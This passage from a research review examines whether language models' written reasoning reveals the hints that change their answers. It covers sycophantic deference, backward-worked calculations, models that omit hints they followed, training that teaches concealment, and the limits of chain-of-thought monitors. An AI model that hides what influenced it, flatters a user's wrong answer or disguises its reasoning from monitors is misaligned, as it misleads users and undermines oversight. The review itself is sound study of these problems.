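| Grok 4 | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.4% | 43.2% |

GPT-5 behaved as the account predicts, while for GPT-OSS-120B the ability to solve the problem made almost no difference. Petrov and colleagues say that all the models deferred substantially more on unsolved problems, but GPT-OSS-120B's gap was only 0.8 points. An automatic judge decided which proofs were correct, and its mistakes may have narrowed the gaps. A model that can derive the truth evidently may still defer if it doesn't attempt the derivation, and a request to prove a statement gives it less reason to attempt one than a question with a suggested answer does.

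Reasoning can even increase deference. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested six models on about 3,000 maths and knowledge questions with the suggestion "I think the answer is X". When the models had originally been right, reasoning made five of the six less likely to switch to the suggested option. In Qwen-2.5-7B, for instance, the switch rate fell from 38.3% to 8.2%. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose from 8.1% to 17.2%, and from 16.0% to 25.1% when the suggestion came from a Stanford professor. General instability is an unlikely cause, since Claude switched to a third option only about 4% of the time with or without reasoning. The recomputation account does not obviously explain Claude's increase.

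A model that follows suggestions less often may still change its original answer. Reasoning halved how often Llama-3.1-8B changed a correct answer to the suggested option, from 50.5% to 25.1%, but the share of answers that moved to a third option rose from 4% to 31%.

Feng and colleagues also examined what three of the models wrote when their reasoning ended in the suggested answer. On maths and knowledge questions, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly switched to the suggested one at the end. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer.

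### Working backwards from the user's answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a calculation error of this kind was not an accident. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model can't directly compute such a cosine, but it gave the value as 0.8, which leads to 5 × 0.8 = 4. The true cosine is about 0.755 (in radians), which gives 3.8. The model's working looks like an ordinary calculation with some rounding.

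Anthropic's researchers used a method that breaks a model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the number 4. It then traces which features contributed to the next token. Here, the 0.8 depended on the 4 in the user's message and on the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had divided 4 by 5 to get an intermediate result that would lead to the user's answer.

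The researchers checked this by intervening in the model. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the output away from 0.8. They also changed the number the user suggested, and the model's working consistently arrived at the new number. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine, the trace showed the model computing the square root of 64, and the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

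This pair of problems fits the recomputation account well. The model, the form of the question and the type of hint were the same, and the model followed the hint only where it couldn't do the calculation. But these are hand-picked examples from one model, so they show that backward reasoning can happen but not how often. Anthropic also warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools, and that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person a few hours.

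The trace also doesn't explain why the model used the hint at all, because the method doesn't follow how attention patterns form. The heads that Gupta and colleagues found may explain this, but that study looked at other models, mostly in multiple-choice tests without reasoning.

Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for signs of such reasoning across thousands of questions. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on cases where the chain of thought did not mention the hint. Before the model wrote anything, a probe could predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5-nano could after reading the entire chain of thought. Another probe could usually identify the hinted option at the start of the reasoning, did little better than chance in the middle, and improved again near the end. The models seem to return to the hint as they approach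 an answer.

A probe's early prediction may reflect the model's uncertainty about the question rather than a decision already made. Gupta and colleagues found that models were more likely to switch to the suggested answer when they were less confident without the cue, although artificially raising their confidence did not reliably prevent this. In three small open-weight models, Feng and colleagues tracked the internal preference between the original and suggested answers during reasoning. When reasoning restored the original answer, the models had initially leaned towards the suggestion and moved away from it as they wrote.

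## Does the written reasoning mention the hint that changed the answer?

The written reasoning often does not mention the hint that changed the answer. Measured rates of mention range from almost 0% to about 90%, depending on the model, the hint and what researchers count as a mention.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's written reasoning can omit the hint that changed its answer. In one test, they rearranged the options in the solved examples so that the correct answer was always (A), without pointing out the pattern. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions. Across 13 reasoning tasks, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points. The models wrote plausible explanations for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

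Those were ordinary chat models. Reasoning models, with their longer chains of thought, have more opportunity to mention a hint.

### Anthropic's six hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the harder GPQA. They asked each question with and without a hint, which took one of six forms.

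| Hint | What the prompt contains when the hinted answer is A |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is A |
| Consistency | An earlier reply, attributed to the model, that gives A |
| Visual pattern | A black square beside the right option in every solved example, and beside A in the new question |
| Metadata | A block of data tags that lists A as the answer |
| Grader hacking | Code for a grading program that accepts only A |
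| Unethical information | A statement that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer A |

Some hints pointed to the right answer and others to a wrong one. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's did so 39% of the time, averaged across hint types. For hints involving unauthorised access, Claude's rate was higher, at 41%, and R1's was lower, at 19%.

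Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers doesn't explain the omissions. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions. In relative terms, Claude's rate was 44% lower on GPQA than on MMLU, and R1's was 32% lower.

### Correcting for accidental switches

Random variation in the model's answers would have caused some of these switches without any hint. When a model switches to the hinted option by chance, the hint has not influenced the answer, so counting those cases as failures to mention the hint makes the acknowledgement rate look too low. Anthropic's researchers estimated the number of chance switches from switches to options that no hint had suggested.

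Suppose each question has n options. With the hint, the model moves to the hinted option on a share p of questions and to some other new option on a share q. There are n − 2 of these other options, so q/(n − 2) is the accident rate for each one. If accidents are equally likely to land on the hinted option, the share of switches that the hint really caused is

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

and the corrected acknowledgement rate is the raw rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%.

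For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. After the hint is added, it switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and to one of the other two new options on 40. That is an average of 20 switches to each unhinted option, so about 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted option probably weren't caused by the hint either. This makes α, the estimated share of those switches caused by the hint, 0.9. If 45 of the 200 chains of thought mention the hint, the raw rate is 22.5% and the corrected rate is 22.5% / 0.9 = 25%.

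The correction works less well when the hint is right. A model that got a question wrong may solve it on a second attempt, so accidental switches are more likely to be to the correct option than to the others. If 80 of the 200 switches in the example were successful second attempts, the true rate would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) raises this problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated Anthropic's original test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same result within the margin of error. For its own experiments, it replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems with whole-number answers, and used only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a hint.

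### Training on hints

The same Anthropic study tested whether reinforcement learning would make a model mention hints more often. The researchers trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, with rewards that depended only on the final answer. They expected a model that relied more on its written reasoning to also write down more of what influenced it. How often the model mentioned hints rose at first, by 63% and 41% in relative terms on the two benchmarks, but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, even with much more training.

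In another experiment, Claude was rewarded for choosing wrong answers suggested by hints. It learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the training environments it mentioned the hint in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time. Sometimes it argued for the wrong answer, and sometimes it argued for the right one and then abruptly switched.

These rewards depended only on the answer, so the model gained nothing by mentioning the hint. A model can learn the same habit when the hints are usually right. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), 75% of the hints in a set of arithmetic training problems were correct. As ordinary reinforcement learning continued, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, while its rate of mentioning hints stayed low and unstable. (Training methods that specifically target disclosure did much better.)

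### Compared with ordinary models

An acknowledgement rate of 39% is low, but ordinary chat models acknowledge hints much less often. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three reasoning models with seven ordinary ones on MMLU questions. They counted an acknowledgement only if the chain of thought indicated that the model would otherwise have chosen a different option. Repeating the hint was not enough.

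| Cue | Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Black squares | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

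DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base model as R1, acknowledged the professor only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1. The difference therefore probably comes from later training.

Chua and Evans suspect that reward models are partly responsible for ordinary chat models leaving out the cue. Developers of these models often use a reward model to score the whole response, including the reasoning, and it may give a confident explanation a higher score than one that defers to a professor. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, it generally gave higher scores to the ones that left out the cue. They call this indirect evidence because they did not have the reward models that developers used.

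R1's 59% doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 39%, because the first figure is for a single cue and the second is an average over six. Chua and Evans dealt with accidental switches by using cues with large effects, which changed the reasoning models' answers about 10% to 30% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% for noise. For cues near 10%, noise could still account for a fair number of the cases where the reasoning doesn't mention the cue.

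### Hints that need calculation

Most of these hints give the answer directly, unlike the expressions that Marioriyad and colleagues used in their AIME test. The table shows how often the chain of thought mentioned a correct hint in that test, according to GPT-4o-mini.

| Form of the hint | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A professor gives the answer | 4.2% | 0% |
| A professor gives an expression with two operations | 14.3% | 78.1% |
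| Leaked "restricted data" gives the answer | 3.1% | 5.7% |

Gemini had to evaluate the expression to use it, and its written reasoning usually showed this step. GPT-4o's 14.3% is harder to interpret. Its accuracy rose by only 8 points with the expression, so it may have ignored the hint most of the time.

These percentages are shares of all usable responses, including those whose answers the hint didn't change, so they aren't acknowledgement rates. When GPT-4o was given the leaked answer, its correct answers rose from 17 to 68, a gain of 51, but only 3 responses mentioned the leak. Its acknowledgement rate therefore can't have been much above 3 in 51, or 6%.

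Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that models use leaked answers without mentioning them but more often acknowledge a professor's opinion. When the hints were correct on their logic problems, models mentioned the leak 1% to 3% of the time and the professor 17% to 47% of the time. The conclusion doesn't hold on AIME, where both rates were close to zero when the hint stated the correct answer directly.

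### The choice of judge

The same chain of thought can count as an acknowledgement in one study and an omission in another. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the six-hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that all pointed to wrong answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation.

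Young also classified the responses in another way. A program searched for phrases such as "the professor said", and a panel of three language models judged the cases where it found none. The two methods gave very different results for some hints. (The table leaves out the visual pattern, which caused only 186 switches.)

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
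| Consistency | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader hacking | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models acknowledged the professor's opinion more often than any other hint when measured by keyword search, but less often than any other hint except consistency when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Reasoning models often restate the prompt, and a keyword search counts that as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 instead judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint.

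A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports overall rates for the same 10,276 switches: 74.4% using keywords alone, 82.6% using keywords followed by the panel, and 69.7% using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. A 10-point difference between two studies with different judges may therefore be due entirely to the judges.

The choice of judge may also help explain why R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the R1 model available online may have changed between the studies. Anthropic included correct hints, which probably lowered R1's score. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that follows a helpful hint may also be able to justify the answer without it.

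All of these rates come from the reasoning text, which users often can't see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts in Young's data mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing the acknowledgement, but final answers are usually short and omit most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the mentions.

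### Asking the model afterwards

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested whether models overlook the hints that their reasoning leaves out. The study gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, questions with misleading hints, then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced them. Their original responses mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, but when asked afterwards, they reported noticing it in 99.4%. Mehta concludes that models see hints and deliberately leave them out.

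The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the 20.7% covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint. In one example, a tag marked the wrong expansion of "GDP" as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the correct answer without mentioning the tag, and later explained that it had seen the tag and disregarded it, so the omission didn't hide a change of answer. Of the main experiment's 5,788 trials, 2,101 ended in a correct answer with no mention of the hint, and only 382 ended in the hinted answer with no mention of it.

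Mehta's method of detecting mentions of the hint is also unreliable. A program searched each response for terms such as "hint", "notice", "expert" and "note that", and nobody checked a sample by hand. The program would count both a response that begins "I see no hints here" and a chemistry answer containing "note that gold is a metal" as acknowledging the hint.

This problem is most serious in the test of explicit instructions. When Mehta told the models to look for hints and report them, the mention rate rose to 100%. But when the questions contained no hints, the program still counted a mention in 68.2% of responses. Mehta treats these as false reports, but many could be correct statements that there was no hint. In a separate comparison, accuracy was lower with the instruction (27.7% versus 43.6%), and the models followed the hint more often (53.2% versus 29.5%). The questions were not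 matched between conditions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of these gaps.

The 99.4% may be too high because the follow-up question suggests that there was a hint, which Mehta acknowledges may have encouraged models to say yes. The paper's figures also conflict. One table lists 317 trials in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it and then denied noticing it, but the reported confirmation rates imply only about 33 denials.

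### Reasons inserted into the reasoning

Detecting a hint is different from identifying it as the cause of a changed answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the cause easier to identify by inserting it into the model's own reasoning text. They used 50 requests for lists that nearly always include a certain item. For example, Einstein appeared in more than 99% of ordinary responses to a request for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

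The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning that gave a reason to avoid that item. An extreme reason for avoiding Einstein was hatred of humans, and a plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him. They counted a reply as disclosure only if the model gave the inserted reason as its own.

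| Model | Item still listed: extreme reason | Item still listed: plausible reason | Disclosure: extreme reason | Disclosure: plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted sentence clearly affected the lists, but when asked about the omission, the models usually gave another reason, such as wanting to include a range of scientific fields.

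R1's reported disclosure rates may be too low. The researchers report asking follow-up questions about all 30,000 responses with an inserted reason, which would include those that still listed the item. A model that listed Einstein can't explain why it left him out. If R1's disclosures all came from responses that omitted the item, its rate for plausible reasons would be about 63%, not 35.3%. The same adjustment would raise its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%.

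Qwen3-235B usually disclosed a plausible reason, so it could report what the inserted text said. Its low disclosure rate for extreme reasons may come from training that discourages hateful statements. Even then, the omissions would be a problem for anyone relying on the explanation, because extreme reasons are the kind a developer would most want to know about.

People also give confident explanations that leave out what influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who judged four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about what would cause it, rather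 than by observing their own thinking. A model's stated preference for a range of fields may be a similar kind of explanation. But the shoppers had no record of what had influenced them, whereas the inserted sentence was still available to at least some of the models, since a few of their replies described it.

### Cues in emails and files

An AI agent may learn what a user wants from an email or browsing history it retrieves, rather than from a direct suggestion. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, studied this with 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model has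 to infer them. It appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

For answers that matched the user's preference, the researchers measured how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the preference. All 15 models did this more often when the cue was a plain summary than when it was raw material, and more often when the cue came from the user than from a tool. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

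Some of the matching answers may have been coincidences. Each scenario appeared with both preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and took a side could still match it about half the time. Answers matched the cue 43% to 58% of the time, depending on how it was presented. The researchers excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If cues from tools had less influence, more of their matches would be coincidences, which would exaggerate the gap.

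Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points for any model. Mehta's monitoring notice raised the mention rate only slightly, from 20.7% to 21.8%. When Gema and colleagues instead asked models to attribute information to its source, the gap narrowed for seven of the 15, though for some this was partly because they silently used the user's own cues more often.

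### Rates for newer models

The figures of 25% and 39% describe two models from early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. Among newer closed models, GPT-5.5 was the most likely of 11 to leave out a simple hint it had followed, according to the LessWrong post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. It was only moderately likely to follow the hint, so how often a model follows hints is a poor guide to whether it will mention them.

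It is hard to measure how often a model mentions the hints it follows when it rarely follows them. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of METR's hints more than 85% of the time, and reports that Anthropic had a similar problem when it evaluated Claude Opus 4. METR therefore had to use an unnatural prompt that encouraged models to use the hints, which could also make the models more likely to mention them.

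OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on a related property, monitorability, which is how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The card describes a "substantial decrease" from previous models, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. This decrease can't be converted into an acknowledgement rate, because a monitor may detect that a model used a hint even if the reasoning never mentions it. For the same reason, Zaman and Srivastava caution that an omission alone doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful.

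## Does silence about a hint mean the reasoning is unfaithful?

Silence about a hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, because a chain of thought that never mentions the hint may still have produced the answer. Reasoning that does mention the hint may also have had no effect. Researchers have to change the reasoning or the model and see whether the answer changes to find out if it depends on the written reasoning. In most such experiments, answers depend on the reasoning more on hard questions than on easy ones.

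### Omission as incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers who call reasoning unfaithful because it doesn't mention a hint confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A transformer spreads its computation over many layers, and a few sentences can't list everything that influenced the result. In one of their examples, a model given a hint reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. The text doesn't mention the hint, but the hint may have influenced the answer through that misreading.

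Zaman and Srivastava tested five open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on school science and general knowledge questions. As in earlier studies, most chains of thought left out the hint that had changed the answer. For the three smallest models, about 80% or more did. The researchers then ran other tests on the chains that left out the hint.

The first test replaces the whole chain of thought with "..." and asks for the answer again:

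F = 1 if M(x_h, "...") ≠ M(x_h, c_h), otherwise 0

Here M is the model's answer, x_h is the question with the hint, and c_h is the reasoning the model wrote. If the answer changes, the reasoning counts as faithful because it contributed to the answer.

The second test adjusts the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step, then asks for an answer without any reasoning:

F = 1 if M⁽ⁱ⁾(x_h) ≠ M(x_h) for at least one step i, otherwise 0

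M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the model after unlearning step i. The table shows how many of the silent chains passed each test.

| Model | Hint | Questions | Passed filler test | Passed unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Professor | ARC-Easy (school science) | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | Professor | ARC-Easy | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | Professor | StrategyQA | 0 of 83 | 0 of 83 |
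| Qwen3-32B | Black squares | OpenbookQA (school science) | 47 of 65 (72%) | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Metadata | OpenbookQA | 1 of 471 (0.2%) | not tested |

Many chains of thought that didn't mention the hint still passed the faithfulness test, which supports the claim that omission alone doesn't prove unfaithfulness. But in some settings, hardly any passed. For example, when metadata contained the answer, Llama-3.3-70B almost always gave that answer with or without its reasoning.

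The unlearning test is lenient because one influential step is enough to pass. For Gemma, the researchers chose a setting that left at least 95% of answers to other questions unchanged. If unlearning each step had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a five-step chain would pass by accident 23% of the time. The test also compares two answers given without reasoning, so it can show that the knowledge in a step supports the answer, but not that the model used the step it wrote.

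### How much of the hint's effect passes through the text?

A third test, causal mediation analysis, splits a hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted option when the model sees question x and reasoning c. With x_h and c_h as before, and x and c for the question and reasoning without the hint,

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

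indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted option starts with a probability of 5%. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 15%, a direct effect of 10 points. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning written with the hint present raises it from 5% to 45%, an indirect effect of 40 points.

When the three smaller models didn't mention a professor's hint in their reasoning, the hint still had a statistically significant effect on their answers through that reasoning, on every set of questions. Metadata, which states the answer, mostly affected answers directly, while the black squares worked more through the reasoning. Qwen3-32B was an exception, because the reasoning it wrote after seeing metadata made the hinted option less likely.

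Zaman and Srivastava conclude that when reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it isn't purely a justification added afterwards, but the positive indirect effects don't fully establish this. Even if the hint had already determined the answer and the model then wrote an argument for it, that argument would probably still favour the hinted option when pasted into a prompt without the hint. The test shows that the text can influence the answer, but not that it describes how the model originally chose the answer.

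### Sixteen chances to mention the hint

If a model leaves out the hint only because its account is selective, it might mention the hint on another attempt. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and measured *faithful@k*, the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint:

faithful@k = average of 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

For each question, n responses switched to the hinted answer, and m of those mention the hint as an influence. The fraction is the chance that none of k randomly drawn responses mentions the hint as an influence.

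With the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B reached about 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples generally made little difference for these three models when the hint was metadata or black squares.

A high score at k = 16 is compatible with a low rate of mention in each response. If each response independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

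1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

Someone who reads one response would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. Users normally get one response, so faithful@16 is a poor measure of what they will learn from it.

Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that the measure just picks out the occasional good response. They reply that if models mentioned hints at random, the scores should grow similarly for every type of hint, perhaps from different starting rates. Instead, the scores rose sharply for the professor hint and hardly at all for the others. They take this to suggest that the type of hint determines whether a model can acknowledge it.

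But different starting rates are enough to produce that contrast. If a single response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentions it (k = 16) is 89%. If the single-response chance is 0.5%, the chance at k = 16 is 8%. The paper's own counts from single responses fit this simpler explanation fairly well. The figures in the table are averages over the three sets of questions, calculated as if every response to a given set had the same chance of mentioning the hint.

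| Model and hint | Mention rate in single responses | Chance of a mention in 16, if independent | Reported faithful@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, professor | 17% to 20% | 96% | about 90% |
| Llama-3-8B, professor | 1% to 8% | 41% | below 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, professor | 0% to 6% | 29% | below 50% |
| Gemma-3-4B, metadata | under 1% | 10% | little growth |

Mistakes by the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, may also have inflated the scores. On 100 responses that people had labelled, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava are less concerned about false mentions than missed ones because their other tests use only the silent cases. That is reasonable for those tests, but faithful@k counts mentions, and one false mention in 16 responses is enough to raise it.

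### Clues that a model has to work out

A model can use a hint that simply states the answer without writing anything about it, so METR created 131 clues of varying difficulty and tested them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. One harder clue was a note in a software project that gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. METR asked each model to decode the clues immediately to find out which ones needed written work. It classed a clue as needing a chain of thought if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less.

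METR gave the clues with maths problems that the model had never solved without one, because models often get multiple-choice questions right by chance. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on GPQA Diamond without clues, the second run got 16 of the first run's 52 wrong answers right.

METR judged faithfulness by two standards. The strict one required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, and models often failed it even when the clue was complex. The relaxed one also accepted reasoning that showed every major step in using the clue. For the clue "7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it had dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. This would pass the relaxed standard because it shows the calculation, even though it hides the source and so fails the strict one.

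METR found only three chains of thought that plausibly failed the relaxed standard, out of 21,272 with clues that took written work to use. Even in those three, the model may have solved the original problem instead of using the clue.

This result follows partly from the design, because a model that can't decode a clue without writing has to write something. The writing could still have been in code or too compressed for anyone to follow, but METR found it readable. Professional prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make the models disguise their reasoning and didn't overturn that result for the hard clues.

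METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the prompt, and asked it whether the model that wrote the reasoning had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the cases with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without one. It detected about 99% even when the clue needed no written work. Reasoning that omits the clue can therefore still look different from a real solution.

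The detector's task was easier than it would be in ordinary use. The model couldn't solve the problems in the cases with clues but had solved the others at least once, so the detector could have picked up on differences in difficulty. False alarms would also matter more if clue use were rare, since about 97% of the alarms would be false if only one chain in 1,000 used a clue.

METR distinguishes simple behaviour from complex behaviour. A model can flatter a user or show bias against a job applicant without writing out any steps, so its written reasoning may not reveal the behaviour. A plan to sabotage a project probably takes more work and is more likely to appear in the text. The boundary depends on the model and will move as models learn to do more without writing out steps.

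### Cutting off and corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also test, without using a hint, whether a model's answers depend on its reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there.

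In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 0.24 × 0.30 = 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows how often each change led to a different answer, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Different answer after cutting | Different answer after a mistake | Accuracy without → with reasoning |
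|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU | 12% | 21% | 68% → 71% |
| ARC-Easy | 2% | 7% | 96% → 96% |

The LogiQA results show that an answer can depend on reasoning that doesn't improve accuracy. The reasoning changed many answers, but it corrected about as many as it made wrong.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, which didn't improve accuracy, though Claude Opus 4.5 later gained a few points from meaningless text. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy either, so the exact wording probably didn't carry useful hidden information.

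On seven of the eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The researchers took this as a sign that larger models produce less faithful reasoning. A more cautious interpretation is that the larger model depended less on the written reasoning. If it could already answer a question without that reasoning, its explanation might still have been accurate.

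### The effect of difficulty

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied difficulty with newer, smaller models. For each question a model had answered correctly in several steps, they corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Some corruptions changed a number or an operation. Others denied a fact or confidently asserted a wrong answer. The table shows how often the model ended up with a wrong answer. (BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.)

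| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the corrupted step caused more errors on the sets where the model was less accurate without it. The DeepSeek model, trained on the output of a reasoning model, made fewer errors than Llama on all three sets and didn't follow the same pattern. Jia and Mu attribute this to the model's tendency to check its work.

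The type of corruption also differed between the sets, so Jia and Mu ran extra tests on Gemma. On GSM8K, false statements led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, not much more than changed numbers did. On a harder arithmetic task, changed numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time. In a statistical model fitted to 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of corruption for 0.8%.

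The type of corruption mattered more than that split suggests. On the same hard arithmetic task, false statements led to wrong answers only 18.6% of the time, 46 points less often than changed numbers. Difficulty and whether the corrupted step is part of the calculation both matter a great deal.

Suggestibility may explain some of the effect. Among MMLU subjects, Gemma's error rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Questions about global facts mostly test recall, so a long chain of reasoning adds little. But a confident false statement placed in the reasoning works much like an answer hint, and models follow such hints more often when their confidence is low.

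The scoring also exaggerated the gap. The original labels gave BIG-Bench Hard an error rate of 44%, but people who checked a random sample found a rate of 24%. That was still higher than MMLU's 15% and GSM8K's 0%.

A model that recovers from a corrupted step may have noticed the mistake and used the earlier, correct steps, so recovery doesn't mean that it ignores its reasoning. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recovery from explicit correction, but the results depended heavily on the judge's prompt. Across four versions of that prompt, silent recoveries made up between 4% and 89% of the cases without a wrong answer.

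### Which steps change the outcome?

Corrupting a step creates text that the model would probably never have written. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead left the reasoning alone and restarted the model from each point in it. They defined the importance of step a, after earlier text s, as its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The researchers sampled 50 continuations from just before each reasoning step and 50 from just after it, to estimate the model's chance of reaching its original final answer from each point. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points.

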